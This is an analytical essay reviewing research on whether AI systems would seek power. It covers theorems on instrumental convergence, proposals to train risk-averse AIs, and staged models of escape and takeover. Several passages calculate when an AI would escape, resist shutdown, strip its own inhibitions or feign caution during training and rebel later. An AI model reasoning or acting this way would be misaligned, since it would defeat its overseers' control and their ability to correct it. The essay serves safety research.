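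His results also apply when seeking power is risky. Suppose the AI can either stay where it is or try for a more powerful position and risk a bad outcome. If the new position is better by interiority, any agent that isn't indifferent between all the outcomes will try for it, as long as the chance of failure is small enough. If it is better only by inclusion, some agents would accept a risk and others would not.

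The chance of failure an AI would accept depends on its goal. In the contract example, suppose an AI only wants A to win, and more computing power could raise A's chances from 60% to 80%. If a failed attempt to get that power meant that A was certain to lose, the AI would accept up to a 25% chance of failure. Another AI might only want to prevent C from winning, and the power could raise its chances of doing so from 80% to 90%. If a failed attempt meant that C was certain to win, this AI would accept only about an 11% chance of failure. The two AIs' success thresholds are therefore 75% and about 89%, assuming neither dislikes the path itself. Tarsney's theorem guarantees that both thresholds are below 100%, but it doesn't determine their values.

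### Why positions can't always be ranked

Real choices rarely let an agent keep every option it had. Tarsney therefore also compares sets of lotteries after relabelling the outcomes, so that being able to make A or B win counts as equal power to being able to make B or C win. If one set fits strictly inside another after relabelling, a random agent is still more likely than not to choose the larger one.

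This can fail if the smaller set only fits against the edge of the larger one. Suppose the first option gives A a 1/2 chance, B a 1/3 chance and C a 1/6 chance. The second lets the AI give B either a 1/2 or a 2/3 chance, with C's chance still 1/6 and A getting the rest. The second option offers more lotteries, but all of them favour B over A. An AI that prefers A to B will choose the first option, and one that prefers B to A will choose the second. These preferences are equally likely, so the AI is no more likely to choose the second option than the first.

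Tarsney proves that no measure can rank every pair of positions by which one a random agent is more likely to choose. His argument works for three or more outcomes, and the version below uses five companies competing for the contract.

The AI can choose between a veto and a promotion. With the veto, it rules out one company of its choice, and the other four each have a 1/4 chance. With the promotion, it gives one company of its choice a 3/7 chance, and the other four each have a 1/7 chance.

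| Type of agent | Value of the veto | Value of the promotion |
|---|---|---|
| Easy to please: four companies are worth 1, one is worth 0 | 1 | 6/7 |
| Hard to please: one company is worth 1, four are worth 0 | 1/4 | 3/7 |

An easy-to-please agent chooses the veto to be sure of avoiding the one result it dislikes, while a hard-to-please agent chooses the promotion. A random agent will therefore almost certainly choose the veto if nearly all agents are easy to please, and the promotion if nearly all are hard to please. Tarsney's assumptions about random goals allow either case, since they require only that every company is equally likely to be the favourite.

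Tarsney considers one natural measure of power, which is the highest probability the agent could give a group of outcomes, averaged over every possible group. In the example with five companies, the veto scores about 0.62 and the promotion about 0.63, but this slight difference in power doesn't help predict what an easy-to-please agent will do. The problem matters less for an agent that could get near-absolute power, because that would let it do almost anything that either option allows.

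### What random desires favour

Gallow also gives his agent random desires, but reaches a more sceptical conclusion than Tarsney. He randomly assigns each complete way the world might go a value for how well it would satisfy the agent. Every world has the same expected value, each world's value is as likely to be above that average as below it by the same amount, and the values are independent of one another.

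If the agent then makes one choice between two acts with different expected consequences, and has no further choices after that, it is equally likely to prefer either act. This holds even when the choice is between seizing power and not seizing it.

This is compatible with Tarsney's results, which are about a different kind of choice. Each of Gallow's acts gives each possible world a fixed probability. Tarsney compares positions from which the agent can still choose, and one position can be more powerful than another because it offers more lotteries.

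Gallow also lets the agent care about how a result comes about. In the contract example, the AI cares only about which company wins, so more influence can't make it worse off. Gallow would count a win through an honest bid and a win through hacking a competitor as different worlds, and the agent might like one and hate the other. In his own example, an AI that wants above all to calculate pi might not want to take a break from its calculations to repurpose the atoms of humanity. He thinks an argument about what a real AI would do has to allow for such preferences, and that the models used by Benson-Tilsen and Soares and by Turner and colleagues don't.

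How strongly agents converge on power depends partly on whether the model includes their attitudes to the actions they would take to get it. Tarsney accepts that if an agent could have an arbitrarily strong aversion to some kind of action, no amount of extra power would make it certain to choose power. But he argues that someone who knows nothing about the agent should consider an attraction to power-seeking just as likely as an aversion to it. The two might cancel out, leaving agents somewhat more likely than not to choose power, though he says that working this out properly would take another paper. There is no reason to think the two are equally likely in an AI trained to avoid harmful acts.

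When there are more than two options, or a series of choices, Gallow does find three biases.

One bias is towards acts that leave less to chance. When an act could lead to many different worlds, its expected value is an average of many random numbers, which tends to be close to the middle. An act with a nearly certain result is more likely to be either the best option or the worst. Gallow proves this for random values that follow a bell curve. In his illustration with three acts, the agent has about a 38% chance of choosing the act that leaves least to chance, compared with 33% and 29% for the others.

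Another bias is towards keeping its present desires. Suppose the agent will later choose between two prizes, and could first change its desires so that it would choose the first. If it keeps its desires, it gets whichever prize it now prefers, rather than always getting the first. The agent may also care about the change itself, in which case changing its desires and getting the first prize has a separate, third value. Keeping its desires still gives it the better of two random values instead of a single one. If all three values come from the same distribution, it will keep its desires two times out of three.

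For the same reason, the agent favours acts that lead to more choices later. If it is offered a different prize on each of five days and the game ends when it takes one, it will wait on the first day unless it likes the first prize best, and the probability of that is one in five. Gallow finds this bias both in agents that stick to a plan and in agents that decide anew at each step.

This last bias resembles Turner's theorem, but Gallow denies that it is a bias towards power or even survival. In one of his examples, an agent can take a safe option, which keeps it alive and ends the game, or play Russian roulette with a one-in-six chance of death. If it plays and survives, it gets the same choice again. All else being equal, the agent is more likely to play, because playing can lead to more choices. Gallow also doubts that getting rid of people would give an AI more choices, since other agents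 tend to force more decisions on it.

The other biases don't clearly favour power either. An AI that improves its own thinking can't easily predict what it will then do, so self-improvement may leave more to chance. An AI that wants to keep its desires may resist being shut down for modification, but people might help it satisfy those desires as well as threaten them. Gallow also notes that one act can be more likely than another without being likely. Someone asked to pick a number up to a billion is more likely to say 500,000,000 than 456,034, but probably won't say either.

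### Thorstad's objections and how a defender can answer

Thorstad makes three objections to Turner's theorem as an argument for Catastrophic Goal Pursuit. He calls them premise shifting, threat durability and motivational inertness.

*Premise shifting* means that Turner and colleagues prove one claim where the argument needs another. Avoiding shutdown isn't the same as trying to disempower humanity, though it would make an AI that was already trying to do so harder to stop. Turner and colleagues go further only in a conjecture that very patient agents tend to accumulate resources at the expense of others. Power in their sense just puts an agent in a better position to achieve its goals, which would be equally useful to an AI that wanted to save the whales.

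A defender can turn to Benson-Tilsen and Soares for the missing step, because the agent in their model takes resources from others by force when that gains it more than trading. This brings the agent much closer to harming people, but how close depends on how hard people are to rob, which the model doesn't specify.

Another answer is that power is often something people compete for, though Tarsney points out that it isn't always. If friends ordering pizza are all too meek to disagree, each has absolute power over the toppings. But if agents want different things and won't give way, one can get what it wants only if the others can't prevent it. A defender can also say that resisting shutdown is bad enough, since it counts as rogue behaviour on Carlsmith's definition. That would support Goal Pursuit for one modest kind of power, but not Catastrophic Goal Pursuit.

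*Threat durability* is whether the danger would survive an easy fix. Thorstad imagines replacing the shutdown state with Dreamland, a large network of states that could be harmless internal processes such as counting sheep. An agent in Dreamland can move freely between its states but can never leave. If Dreamland is large enough, it contains a copy of everything the two rooms offer, so by Turner's theorem most reward functions favour going there. For example, if Dreamland has ten states, the rooms have four between them, and only one state carries a reward, 10 of the 14 possible placements of that reward send the agent to Dreamland.

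Thorstad thinks this leaves Turner and colleagues with two bad choices. If they accept that agents would go to Dreamland, developers can remove the danger by telling their AIs about Dreamland. If they reply that a sophisticated agent would see that all the dream states are much the same, they can no longer argue that agents avoid shutdown because it is only one state among many.

A defender's better reply is to agree that the dream states are much the same. An AI that wants to make paperclips has no more use for dreaming than for being switched off, so telling it about Dreamland wouldn't make it safe. Dreamland does show that the number of reward functions on each side depends on how the modeller divides the world into states, but not that the danger is easy to fix. To decide which states should count separately, a defender has to say which differences an AI is likely to care about, and that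 requires some knowledge of its goals.

The most serious objection is *motivational inertness*. An agent acts on the values it has, and what it would do if they were rearranged doesn't affect its choice. The agent that gives shutdown a value of 3 will shut itself down, even though it would do something else under most relabellings of its values. The number of such relabellings matters only if the agent could easily have ended up with one of those other sets of values.

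Thorstad compares this to his own choice between helping an old lady across the street and robbing her. He values helping her at 1 and robbing her at −100. Swapping these numbers would make him a robber, but he doesn't think he could easily have turned out that way. Adding the options of blackmailing or murdering her greatly increases the number of relabellings that favour a crime, but hardly increases the chance that he would have grown up to commit one. He argues that an AI with a reasonable ability to learn values, trained on reasonably well-chosen data, is in a similar position.

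Turner and Tadepalli offer a defender a partial answer. They replace the reward function with any setting that affects a decision, and they call a decision procedure *retargetable* if changing the setting can redirect it from one set of outcomes to another. In one example, the setting is a number from 1 to 6, and the procedure chooses A if the number is 1 and B otherwise, so changing a 1 to any other number redirects it from A to B. A procedure that always chooses A isn't retargetable. They show that for most settings, retargetable procedures tend to lead to the larger set of outcomes. An agent that stays alive can reach a larger set of outcomes than one that dies.

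This helps because it doesn't require the AI to maximise reward. *The Veto Variable* notes that Turner himself has argued that trained systems don't optimise reward. Instead of imagining the same agent with rearranged values, a defender can also point out that developers could use much the same training to produce AIs with many different goals. But a majority of possible settings may still not include most of the settings developers would choose. Turner and colleagues conceded in their original paper that designers usually try to specify a good reward function, though they added that it may be hard to find one that doesn't encourage harmful power-seeking.

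A defender can also question the comparison with Thorstad's upbringing, because it assumes that the training will work about as well as his upbringing did. To suggest that it might, Thorstad told GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, to suppose it was a superintelligent computer whose only aim was to cure cancer as quickly as possible, then asked whether it would infect everyone with tumours to speed up its research. It refused and gave sensible moral reasons. This is evidence that the model understood the goal as a person would, but a hypothetical question in a chat is a weak test of what an AI would do if it could gain by causing harm.

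Tarsney thinks even a 50% chance that the first superintelligent AI would tend to seek power is more than enough reason to worry. He would most like to know how likely the AI is to seek power when its chance of success is limited and it would lose a lot by failing. He says that to calculate this, researchers would need well-founded assumptions about which goals the AI is likely to have and how much it would lose by seeking power over people.

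## How much a particular AI would gain from power

Developers often know something about what an AI wants, so they can ask how much it would value a particular gain. For example, one AI might want to calculate as many digits of pi as possible, while another might want to keep a museum's website online. Both could use more computers, but the website AI would soon have as many as it could benefit from.

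### What the payout is worth

How much an AI would gain depends on which power it would get. In *A framework for thinking about AI power-seeking*, Carlsmith warns against asking in the abstract whether an AI would like to take over. The takeover it could achieve might leave it with a damaged world, or one it had to share with other AIs. The same applies to lesser forms of power. An administrator's password might be all the website AI needs, because the AI could use it to stop anyone from deleting the site. The password would be of little use to the pi AI unless the account also controlled a lot of processors.

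How long the power lasts matters as much as how large it is. Suppose the pi AI could take over a computing cluster a hundred times as powerful as its own, but only for the month left on the lease, and would have no computers after that. It would get 100 months' worth of its present computing. If its developer would otherwise let it run for ten years, it can already expect 120 months' worth, so taking over the cluster would leave it with less. Permanent control also matters less to an AI that discounts the future. At a discount rate of 10% a year, the first ten years make up more than 60% of the value of holding the same power forever.

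The AI also has to consider how much further the power would advance its goal. If the museum already keeps its website up 99.9% of the time, and control of the data centre would raise that to 99.99%, the website AI would gain about eight hours of uptime a year. Control of every data centre on Earth could add at most another 53 minutes. An AI might still take over the world to be sure of a single paperclip, but only if it had to give up almost nothing to do so.

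The website AI has *diminishing returns* to power, meaning that each further gain in power is worth less to it than the one before. This can happen because extra resources do less for the goal, or because the AI cares less about further progress towards it. The pi AI has no diminishing returns if twice as many processors produce twice as many digits and the AI values every digit equally. Diminishing returns affect the decision to go rogue because they determine how close the value of a small, safe share of resources can come to the value of having everything.

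### A sure share or a gamble for everything

*Omohundro's "basic AI drives" and catastrophic risks* (Shulman, 2010) argues that Omohundro's drives are less threatening when an AI could plausibly defeat humanity but could not be confident of doing so. A lower chance of success also gives the AI less reason to fight. Shulman thought the key question was how the AI's expected utility from cooperating compares with its expected utility from successful aggression and from failure. These are roughly N, A and F in the earlier formula. He suggested that if people couldn't build reliably safe AIs, they could build ones whose demands for resources would be easy to satisfy. He also suggested making credible commitments that would narrow the gap between what an AI gets by cooperating and what it could get by winning.

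In the talk *Risk-averse preferences as an AGI safety technique*, Anna Salamon gave an example from joint work with Shulman. An AI confined to a box is considering escape. It estimates an 80% chance of taking over the universe and a 20% chance of being caught and shut down. If it cooperates instead, it gets a reward.

Suppose an AI values being shut down at 0 and having the whole universe at 100, and has no objection to the acts involved in escaping. If an escape attempt has an 80% chance of gaining it the universe and otherwise ends in shutdown, the attempt is worth 80. An AI that values resources in proportion to their amount, like the pi AI, will try to escape unless people offer it more than 80% of everything. But if a billionth of the universe would give the AI 95% of the possible value, a guaranteed billionth is worth 95, so it will accept that and cooperate. It would try to escape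 only if its chance of success were above 95%.

This assumes the AI trusts the offer. Salamon pointed out that people might break their promise, or society might be too unstable for them to keep it. In this example, the AI needs to be more than about 84% sure of getting the billionth, because 84% of 95 is just under 80. Small promises that people can keep quickly are easier to believe, which is another advantage of an AI that is satisfied with little.

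Salamon also considered a family of AIs that each want copies of a particular genome, up to some maximum number. If the maximum is small, an AI prefers a guaranteed trillionth of the universe to a 10% chance of all of it, because a trillionth is enough to make every copy it wants. If reaching the maximum would take the whole universe, the AI prefers the 10% chance.

If the maximum is far higher still, the AI might risk everything on a tiny chance that unknown physics would give it vastly more resources. It would then want power mainly for physics experiments. Salamon argued that this AI might be fairly cautious too, since controlling twice as much of the universe wouldn't make the experiments twice as likely to succeed. She concluded that most AI systems people could design might have diminishing returns to resources. This is only suggestive, because we can't infer from a few imagined goals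 which goals training will produce.

### Risk aversion as a design goal

This approach is attractive partly because developers don't have to get the AI's goal right. Shulman noted in the abstract *Risk-averse preferences as AGI safety technique* that early systems may not yet have learned the concepts needed to specify what their designers want.

Thornley and MacAskill (2026) apply the idea in *Risk-Averse AIs*, proposing that AI companies train AIs to be *risk-averse in resources*, meaning they have diminishing returns to things like money and computing power. Such an AI would choose $40 for sure over a 50% chance of $100. If its goals turned out to be wrong, people could still pay it to cooperate.

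They recommend a particular pattern called *constant absolute risk aversion*, or CARA. An AI with wealth w, which includes the present value of the payments it expects, would have the utility function

u(w) = 1 − e^(−αw)

The number α determines how fast the returns diminish. If α is 0.01 per dollar, $100 gives the AI 63% of the maximum utility of 1, and $500 gives it over 99%.

Suppose an AI thinks it has a 50% chance of taking over the universe and would have nothing if it failed. The table lists the smallest offer that would make it cooperate, depending on how likely it thinks people are to pay. Thornley and MacAskill calculate the two dollar amounts in the first column of offers, and the other entries follow from the same assumptions.

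| Type of AI | Offer needed if 51% sure of payment | Offer needed if 90% sure of payment |
|---|---|---|
| α = 0.01 | about $394 | about $81 |
| α = 0.000001 | about $3.9 million | about $811,000 |
| Values resources in proportion to their amount | 98% of the universe | 56% of the universe |

At a discount rate of 10% a year, $394 is equivalent to a wage of about 10 cents a day. Thornley and MacAskill recommend paying much more, partly to allow for mistakes about the AI's attitude to risk. But if the AI is less than 50% sure of being paid, no offer is large enough, because even unlimited wealth has a utility of only 1. The proposal therefore doesn't work for an AI that is almost certain it could win.

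An AI can also be too risk-averse. Raising its risk aversion makes it less interested in a huge, uncertain payout, but can also lead it to choose a small, safe theft over cooperating. Suppose it can either cooperate for a 51% chance of $394 or try to steal $10 with a 99% chance of success. With a risk aversion (α) of 0.01 it cooperates, but with an α of 0.1 it tries to steal the $10.

Thornley and MacAskill prefer CARA to other patterns of risk aversion because, under CARA, the AI's choices between gambles don't depend on how rich it already is. A trainer can therefore work out the right choice without knowing what else the AI owns or expects to receive. They also think a sophisticated AI would have little reason to abandon CARA. Some risk-averse agents would accept a long series of gambles that they would refuse one at a time, but a CARA agent that dislikes each of several independent gambles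 also dislikes the whole set.

A harder problem is that an AI that is risk-averse about human welfare might see taking over as safer than cooperating, because taking over could rule out the worst outcomes of an uncontrolled future. Thornley and MacAskill reply that a CARA agent values softening a catastrophe almost as much as preventing one, so it would prefer a higher chance of doing some good with its pay. They admit this doesn't fully solve the problem. If the existing risk of catastrophe were very low, an instruction could multiply it by 1,000. The AI would then obey only if it were more than 99.9% sure that it could still receive and spend its pay in a catastrophe. They advise companies not to combine CARA with the goal of maximising welfare without constraints.

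### One goal that is never satisfied

A real AI may have many goals, and *Can the AI be satisfied to the point where it just leaves us alone?*, part of the online resources for *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, argues that one insatiable goal is enough to make the whole set insatiable. People want only so much oxygen, but they may want to go on improving the world indefinitely. Even an AI that only wanted a car to be red could use more resources to make extra sure of the car's colour, or to defend it from anyone who might paint it blue.

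The objection is right that such an AI would always have some use for more power, but whether it would take a risk to get more depends on how much the insatiable goal matters to it. The AI in Salamon's example, which gets 95% of the possible value from a billionth of the universe, could have several goals. The billionth satisfies all of them but one, and the remaining 5% comes from a goal that can always use more. This AI would still choose a guaranteed billionth over an 80% chance of everything. If the insatiable goal made up 30% of the possible value, the guaranteed billionth would give the AI only about 70%, and it would take the 80% chance instead. Becoming more certain about the car is usually a weak motive, since going from 99.9% certainty to 100% adds very little value.

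The objection is much stronger for a superintelligence that could take over at almost no risk, which is the case the book is mainly about. The online resources add that an AI's wants can be satisfiable and still take a lot of resources to satisfy. An AI that wanted a whole solar system might see people as rivals for it, or destroy their environment while gathering materials. Shulman's proposal therefore depends on the AI's demands being small as well as limited.

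Thornley and MacAskill consider a version of the problem in which developers train an AI to want points that the developers control. The AI might learn to be cautious about points but still value paperclips in proportion to their number. Thornley and MacAskill recommend using real resources instead, because an AI can spend these on almost any goal. A well-informed, rational AI that valued only paperclips, in proportion to their number, would gamble for resources too, so training it not to gamble would have to change its goals, beliefs or rationality. They conjecture that its goals would change, since an AI with false beliefs or poor reasoning would do badly in the rest of its training.

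This is a good reason to train with real resources, but such training may not remove a goal that matters only on a huge scale. Suppose the AI gets 5% of the possible value from a goal whose value grows in proportion to the AI's share of the universe. That goal would have practically no effect on the AI's choice in a gamble for $1,000. Training on small gambles would therefore neither reveal the goal nor put any pressure on the AI to lose it.

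### Whether caution carries over to very large stakes

Risk affects the choices today's models make. *AI as Decision-Maker* (Ouyang, Yun and Zheng, 2025) studied 50 language models and found that training for harmlessness, helpfulness and honesty made them more risk-averse. *Benchmarking AI risk behaviors* (Mikaelson, Adragna and colleagues, 2026) found that newer models were mostly closer to risk-neutral than older ones. The paper suggests this is because newer models more often just calculate the expected value, though Claude Opus 5 was an exception.

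Mikaelson and colleagues also varied the stakes. They offered models a choice between a guaranteed sum and a gamble with equal chances of paying 50% or 150% of its average value. When the average was $10, Claude Opus 5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash would accept a guaranteed sum about 5% lower. When it was $10 million, they would accept about 15% less, or $8.5 million. GPT-5.6 Sol would accept no reduction at the lower stakes and about 8% at the higher. Two smaller models, Qwen3 8B and Llama 4 Maverick, stayed close to risk-neutral throughout.

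The four frontier models became more cautious as the stakes rose, the direction Thornley and MacAskill want. But even the AI in their milder example, with an α of 0.000001, would swap the $10 million gamble for about $5.7 million. The experiment also can't distinguish a model that dislikes risk from one that has little use for more money. Mikaelson and colleagues warn that answers about lotteries may not predict what a model does as an agent.

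Training can make models much more cautious. In *Out-of-Distribution Generalization of Risk Aversion in Language Models*, Zhang, Okoroafor and colleagues (2026) trained models on gambles with prizes of up to $100, then tested them on imaginary gambles for astronomical amounts. A model could "cooperate" for a likelier, smaller prize or "rebel" for a less likely, enormous one. Qwen3-8B cooperated about 2% of the time before training and about 70% after training on worked examples of risk-averse choices. It cooperated 52% of the time after training on pairs of better and worse answers, and 39% when the researchers instead adjusted its internal activity as it ran.

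Zhang and colleagues conclude that this isn't consistent enough for a reliable failsafe. A model with a 70% chance of cooperating each time, independently of its other choices, would have only about a 3% chance of cooperating ten times in a row.

In *Character Training for Risk-Averse Agents*, Dhoot, Pandey and colleagues (2026) tried describing the desired character instead of training on the test format. They wrote statements such as "I am risk-averse" and gave them to one copy of a model as instructions. They then trained another copy, which didn't have the instructions, to respond like the first. The training used open-ended situations, such as planning a budget, rather than menus of numerical gambles.

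The two Gemma models learned to behave almost as cautiously as the copies with instructions, while the two Qwen models improved much less on the standard test. When Dhoot and colleagues changed the format, for example by making the model act through a software tool, the best character-trained Qwen models made the desired choice 90% and 95% of the time, while models trained on the standard format did so 46% to 57% of the time. On Gemma, however, the older methods did as well or better, and the larger character-trained Gemma model was too cautious whenever the gamble was close to the point where it should have been indifferent.

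The training also made all four models prefer immediate rewards more strongly. This could make long-term power less attractive to an AI. Salamon had considered designing AIs that cared too much about the next second to plan an escape, but she noted that such an AI might tamper with whatever clock it used to measure time. Impatience would also make it harder to pay an AI later for work that people can't yet evaluate. At a discount rate of 10% a year, the $394 payment would have to rise to about $633 if it were delayed by five years, and a less patient AI would want more.

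Good results in training would be misleading if an AI already wanted vast resources and understood that it was being trained. It could choose the cautious gambles to avoid having its goals changed, then rebel when it had a real opportunity. Thornley and MacAskill hope that AIs will learn risk aversion before they are capable of this deception. They cite an experiment in which GPT-4o learned to make risk-averse choices from only 32 examples. They also suggest training on prizes below $1,000 and testing on prizes of up to $100,000, but acknowledge that even the larger prizes are still very far from a real chance to take over the world, which no one can safely offer an AI as a test.

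## What the path to power demands and where it can fail

An AI could value power highly and still not seek it, because getting it would take too long, involve acts the AI won't commit, or probably end in shutdown. To find out whether any of these reasons applies, we can break the path into stages and ask how much time and resources each stage would take, what the AI would have to do, how likely someone is to stop it, and what would happen to it if they did. An AI that completes every stage also has to keep the power it has gained.

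### Practical cost, inhibition and failure aversion

Suppose the employee who could steal $10 million from her company decides not to. She might think stealing is wrong, fear prison, or not want to spend every evening for a year on the hacking. Her colleagues see an honest employee in every case. But if a friend offered her a program that did the work in five minutes, she would change her mind only if the time required had been stopping her.

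*Practical cost* is whatever the path uses up, such as time, money and computing power. The earlier formula combined it with inhibition in I, since both make success worth less to the AI. They need separating here because practical cost depends on the AI's goal and abilities, not on what it thinks of the acts. Gallow imagines an AI whose only goal is to bring someone a quart of milk as soon as possible. It may have no objection to hoarding resources first, but hoarding would delay the milk. If the AI had a year to deliver it, that delay wouldn't matter.

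Inhibition is about the acts themselves. A rule against stealing applies to a quick theft as much as to a slow one.

Failure aversion matters only because a takeover attempt might fail. In *A framework for thinking about AI power-seeking*, Carlsmith returns to the example of an AI that takes over the world to protect its single paperclip. He notes that the plan looks less appealing if it carries even a 1% chance that people will shut the AI down and destroy the paperclip. If the AI is already 99.9% sure of keeping its paperclip, attempting a takeover would lower that to 99%.

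| Type of cost | Does it matter if success is certain? | What tends to happen as the AI becomes more capable? |
|---|---|---|
| Practical cost | Yes | It falls, because the AI works faster |
| Inhibition | Yes | It can stay the same |
| Failure aversion | No | It matters less, because the AI fails less often |

One event can involve more than one of these costs. Suppose an AI earns a wage that it can spend on its own goals, as *Risk-Averse AIs* proposes. If it stops working for a week to prepare a rebellion, it loses that week's wages even if the rebellion succeeds, which is a practical cost. If the rebellion fails, it also loses all its future wages, which counts under failure aversion.

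A developer who sees an AI pass up an opportunity to gain power can easily mistake the reason. If the AI declined because the attempt would have used up its computing budget, cheaper hardware could change its decision next year. If it declined because it expected someone to stop it, a lapse in security could change its decision too. If an inhibition held it back, neither change would remove that inhibition, although a capable enough AI might find a way around it.

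Carlsmith mostly treats the path as something the AI dislikes, but allows that it could also draw the AI towards rogue behaviour. For example, an AI trained on security puzzles might come to value breaking into systems for its own sake. This would make I negative in the formula. With a payout of 100, an alternative of 60 and failure at 0, an I of −10 lowers the success threshold from 60% to about 55%.

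### Inhibitions an AI would keep or remove

Carlsmith distinguishes between an AI's *endorsed* and *unendorsed* inhibitions. An AI would remove an unendorsed inhibition if it could, as some people would happily take a pill to cure their fear of flying. It would keep an endorsed one, as most honest people would refuse a pill that made them comfortable with fraud.

As long as the AI can't change itself, the two work equally well. Someone with a phobia stays off the plane just as reliably as someone who refuses to fly on principle. Carlsmith thinks the difference matters when an AI can alter itself or influence the systems that will replace it.

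In an earlier example, an AI with a payout of 100 and an alternative worth 60 disliked the path by 45, so it wouldn't make the attempt even if success were certain. Suppose the AI regards this dislike as a kind of phobia and has a 90% chance of getting rid of it. If the removal goes wrong, its developer shuts it down, which it values at 0. The dislike then no longer rules out the path, because the AI can treat removing it as an extra stage that might fail. It goes ahead if its chance of completing the rest of the path is above about 67%, since 0.9 × 0.67 × 100 is just over 60.

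An AI that endorsed the same inhibition would judge the removal by its present values. Its later self would do things it now objects to, and it would count this against the plan. It would also have a reason to pass the inhibition on to any successor it helped to build. A developer can't tell the two AIs apart by watching them refuse to lie, because they differ in how they would respond to a chance to remove the inhibition.

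An AI that can't remove an unwanted inhibition has to allow for it when planning. Gallow describes two views of how a rational agent should handle a decision made in steps. A *sophisticated* chooser works backwards from what it expects its later self to do. A *resolute* chooser picks the best overall plan and sticks to it, even if a later step no longer looks best when the time comes. If the last stage of a path requires a lie that the AI expects to refuse to tell, a sophisticated AI has no reason to begin. A resolute AI might begin anyway, and so might an AI that could bind its later self to the plan, which Gallow compares to Ulysses having himself tied to the mast.

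### A kingdom that can be won only by ruining it

The path to power can also change the value of the power itself, which the discussion so far has treated as fixed. Carlsmith gives the example of a peaceful, flourishing kingdom. You might place some value on receiving the keys to it. But if you could take it over only by destroying it with nuclear weapons, you would end up ruling a wasteland, which would be worth less to you even if you had no objection to killing anyone.

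If the kingdom is worth 100 intact and 30 in ruins, and you can have 60 by staying at home, you have no reason to attack even if you are certain to win. Removing your inhibitions wouldn't give you one, because A, the value of the payout, would still be 30.

Each path therefore needs its own value of A. If a slow, peaceful way to gain the throne has a 65% chance of success and leaves the kingdom intact, it is worth 65, assuming failure is worth 0. Bombing has a 95% chance of success but is worth only 28.5. A prediction based only on the chance of success would pick the wrong path.

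What counts as ruin depends on the AI's goal. An AI with the goal of calculating pi could still fully achieve it after a war if its computers and their power supply survived. But if the goal is to keep a museum's website online, the war might destroy the museum itself.

Matthew Barnett, commenting on Carlsmith's essay, argues that violent takeover is a poor plan even for an AI that doesn't share human values. Wars are expensive, and anyone whose goals the takeover would hinder has reason to fight back, including other AIs. Another commenter replied that these points just mean takeover wouldn't be easy. Barnett answered that a takeover can be easy and still not be rational. The ruined kingdom example supports Barnett, because the bombing could be very easy and still not be rational. The other commenter's reply is stronger when the problem is resistance, since an AI that met less of it would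 spend less and fail less often.

Allies can also reduce what an AI gains, since they will want a share. Suppose an AI has a 50% chance of taking everything alone, or a 90% chance with an ally that wants half. The pi AI values half the resources at 50 out of 100, so the alliance is worth 45 to it and going alone is worth 50, both less than an alternative worth 60. For an AI that gets 95% of the possible value from half the resources, the alliance is worth 85.5, so it would join. In Shulman's argument, diminishing returns make an AI easier to buy off, but they also make it easier for a rival to recruit if nobody has bought it off first.

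### A path in three stages

Gallow's results mostly concern one-off choices. *Misalignment or misuse?* (2025) objects that realistic cases of dangerous power-seeking would involve sequences of decisions. It adds that Gallow's brief treatment of sequences doesn't contradict the instrumental convergence thesis. Looking at a sequence shows how the answer to whether an AI will seek power can change from one decision to the next, but it doesn't settle the question.

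Suppose an AI has to gain access to a system, take control of its resources, and keep them when the owners respond. Its chances of success at these stages are 90%, 80% and 70%, each given success at the earlier stages. Completing all three is worth 100, the best non-rogue option is worth 60, and failure at any stage is worth 0. The AI has no inhibitions, and the path has no practical drawbacks apart from the risk of failure.

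The chance of completing the whole path is 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.7, or 50.4%. Starting is worth 50.4, so the AI declines.

| Stages the AI no longer has to attempt | Chance of completing the rest | Value of going on | What the AI does |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50.4% | 50.4 | Declines |
| Gaining access | 56% | 56 | Declines |
| Gaining access and taking control | 70% | 70 | Goes on |

Now suppose the AI's operators give it access to the system and control of its resources because it needs them for its job. Going on is worth 70, so the AI tries to keep the resources for itself. Its goals, inhibitions and abilities haven't changed, but someone who had correctly concluded the day before that it would behave well could no longer rely on that conclusion.

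This calculation assumes that the AI's alternative is still worth 60, but an AI with more resources can usually do more of what it wants without going rogue. If the grant raises the value of its job to 72, it will keep working. The effect of handing over power therefore depends on whether it helps the AI's legitimate work more than its chances of seizing the rest.

The AI may also doubt that the opportunity is real. *Risk-Averse AIs* suggests that AIs that don't yet have overwhelming power will recognise that an apparent chance to take over could be a test. Suppose the AI thinks there is a 20% chance that it is in a test, which it would fail by going on. Going on is then worth only 56, so the AI declines.

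**What happens after a failure.** The example treats every failure alike, but an AI that fails at the first stage may end up much better off than one that fails at the last. The AI has a 10% chance of failing at the first stage, an 18% chance of failing at the second, and a 21.6% chance of failing at the third. Suppose a failure at the first stage brings only a mild correction and leaves the AI with 55, while a failure at the second leaves it with 30 and a failure at the third with 0. Starting is then worth 50.4 + 5.5 + 5.4, or 61.3, so the AI now starts, although its chance of success is still 50.4%.

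Valuing failure at 0 was not especially harsh in this example, since failure could just mean shutdown. But an AI that expects to lose almost nothing if its first step fails can try that step and see how it goes.

**Effort and resources already used.** Suppose attempting each stage also takes effort and resources worth 5 to the AI. In the original example, where every failure is worth 0, the AI always attempts the first stage, attempts the second 90% of the time, and attempts the third 72% of the time. Its expected use is 13.1, so starting is worth 37.3. An AI that has already completed two stages has only one more to attempt, and continuing is worth 65. What it used earlier doesn't affect that value.

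The same can happen with acts the AI dislikes. If a path requires a lie at the first stage and nothing objectionable later, the AI's dislike of lying can stop it from starting, but once it has lied, turning back won't undo the lie. A rule against lying works best here if the AI also objects to benefiting from an earlier lie, because that objection still applies at the last stage.

**Multiplying the chances.** Calculations with many stages are easy to get wrong. The wiki entry *multiple stage fallacy* cites the forecaster Nate Silver, who in August 2015 listed six stages that Donald Trump had to pass to win the Republican nomination. Silver gave him at most a 50% chance at each, and so about a 2% chance overall. By late March 2016, Trump had passed four of them. Silver's figures implied that Trump's chance was now 25%, while prediction markets put it at 75%.

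Multiplying the chances of success at each stage is correct if each chance assumes that the earlier stages succeeded. This is hard to do because success at one stage is often evidence about the next. Suppose an AI thinks its owners' security is equally likely to be weak or strong, and that it has a 90% chance of passing each stage if security is weak and a 50% chance if it is strong. The average is 70%, and multiplying three of these gives 34%. But the true chance of completing all three stages is about 43%, because the AI will tend to pass all of them or fail early. An AI that has passed two stages should raise its estimate for the third to about 81%, since it has probably been facing weak security.

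An AI whose operators gave it the first two stages has only one stage left, but it has no new reason to think that stage will be easy.

The entry also warns that some stages on a list may be unnecessary, and that anyone can make an outcome look unlikely by listing enough stages. If each of ten stages has a 90% chance, the overall chance is about 35%. A long list of obstacles is therefore weak evidence that a path is safe until someone has checked that the AI has to pass every one.

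### Small gains along the way

Each stage of the path brings an AI some power, such as access to a system, even if it goes no further. Each stage is therefore a small gain in itself, with its own short path.

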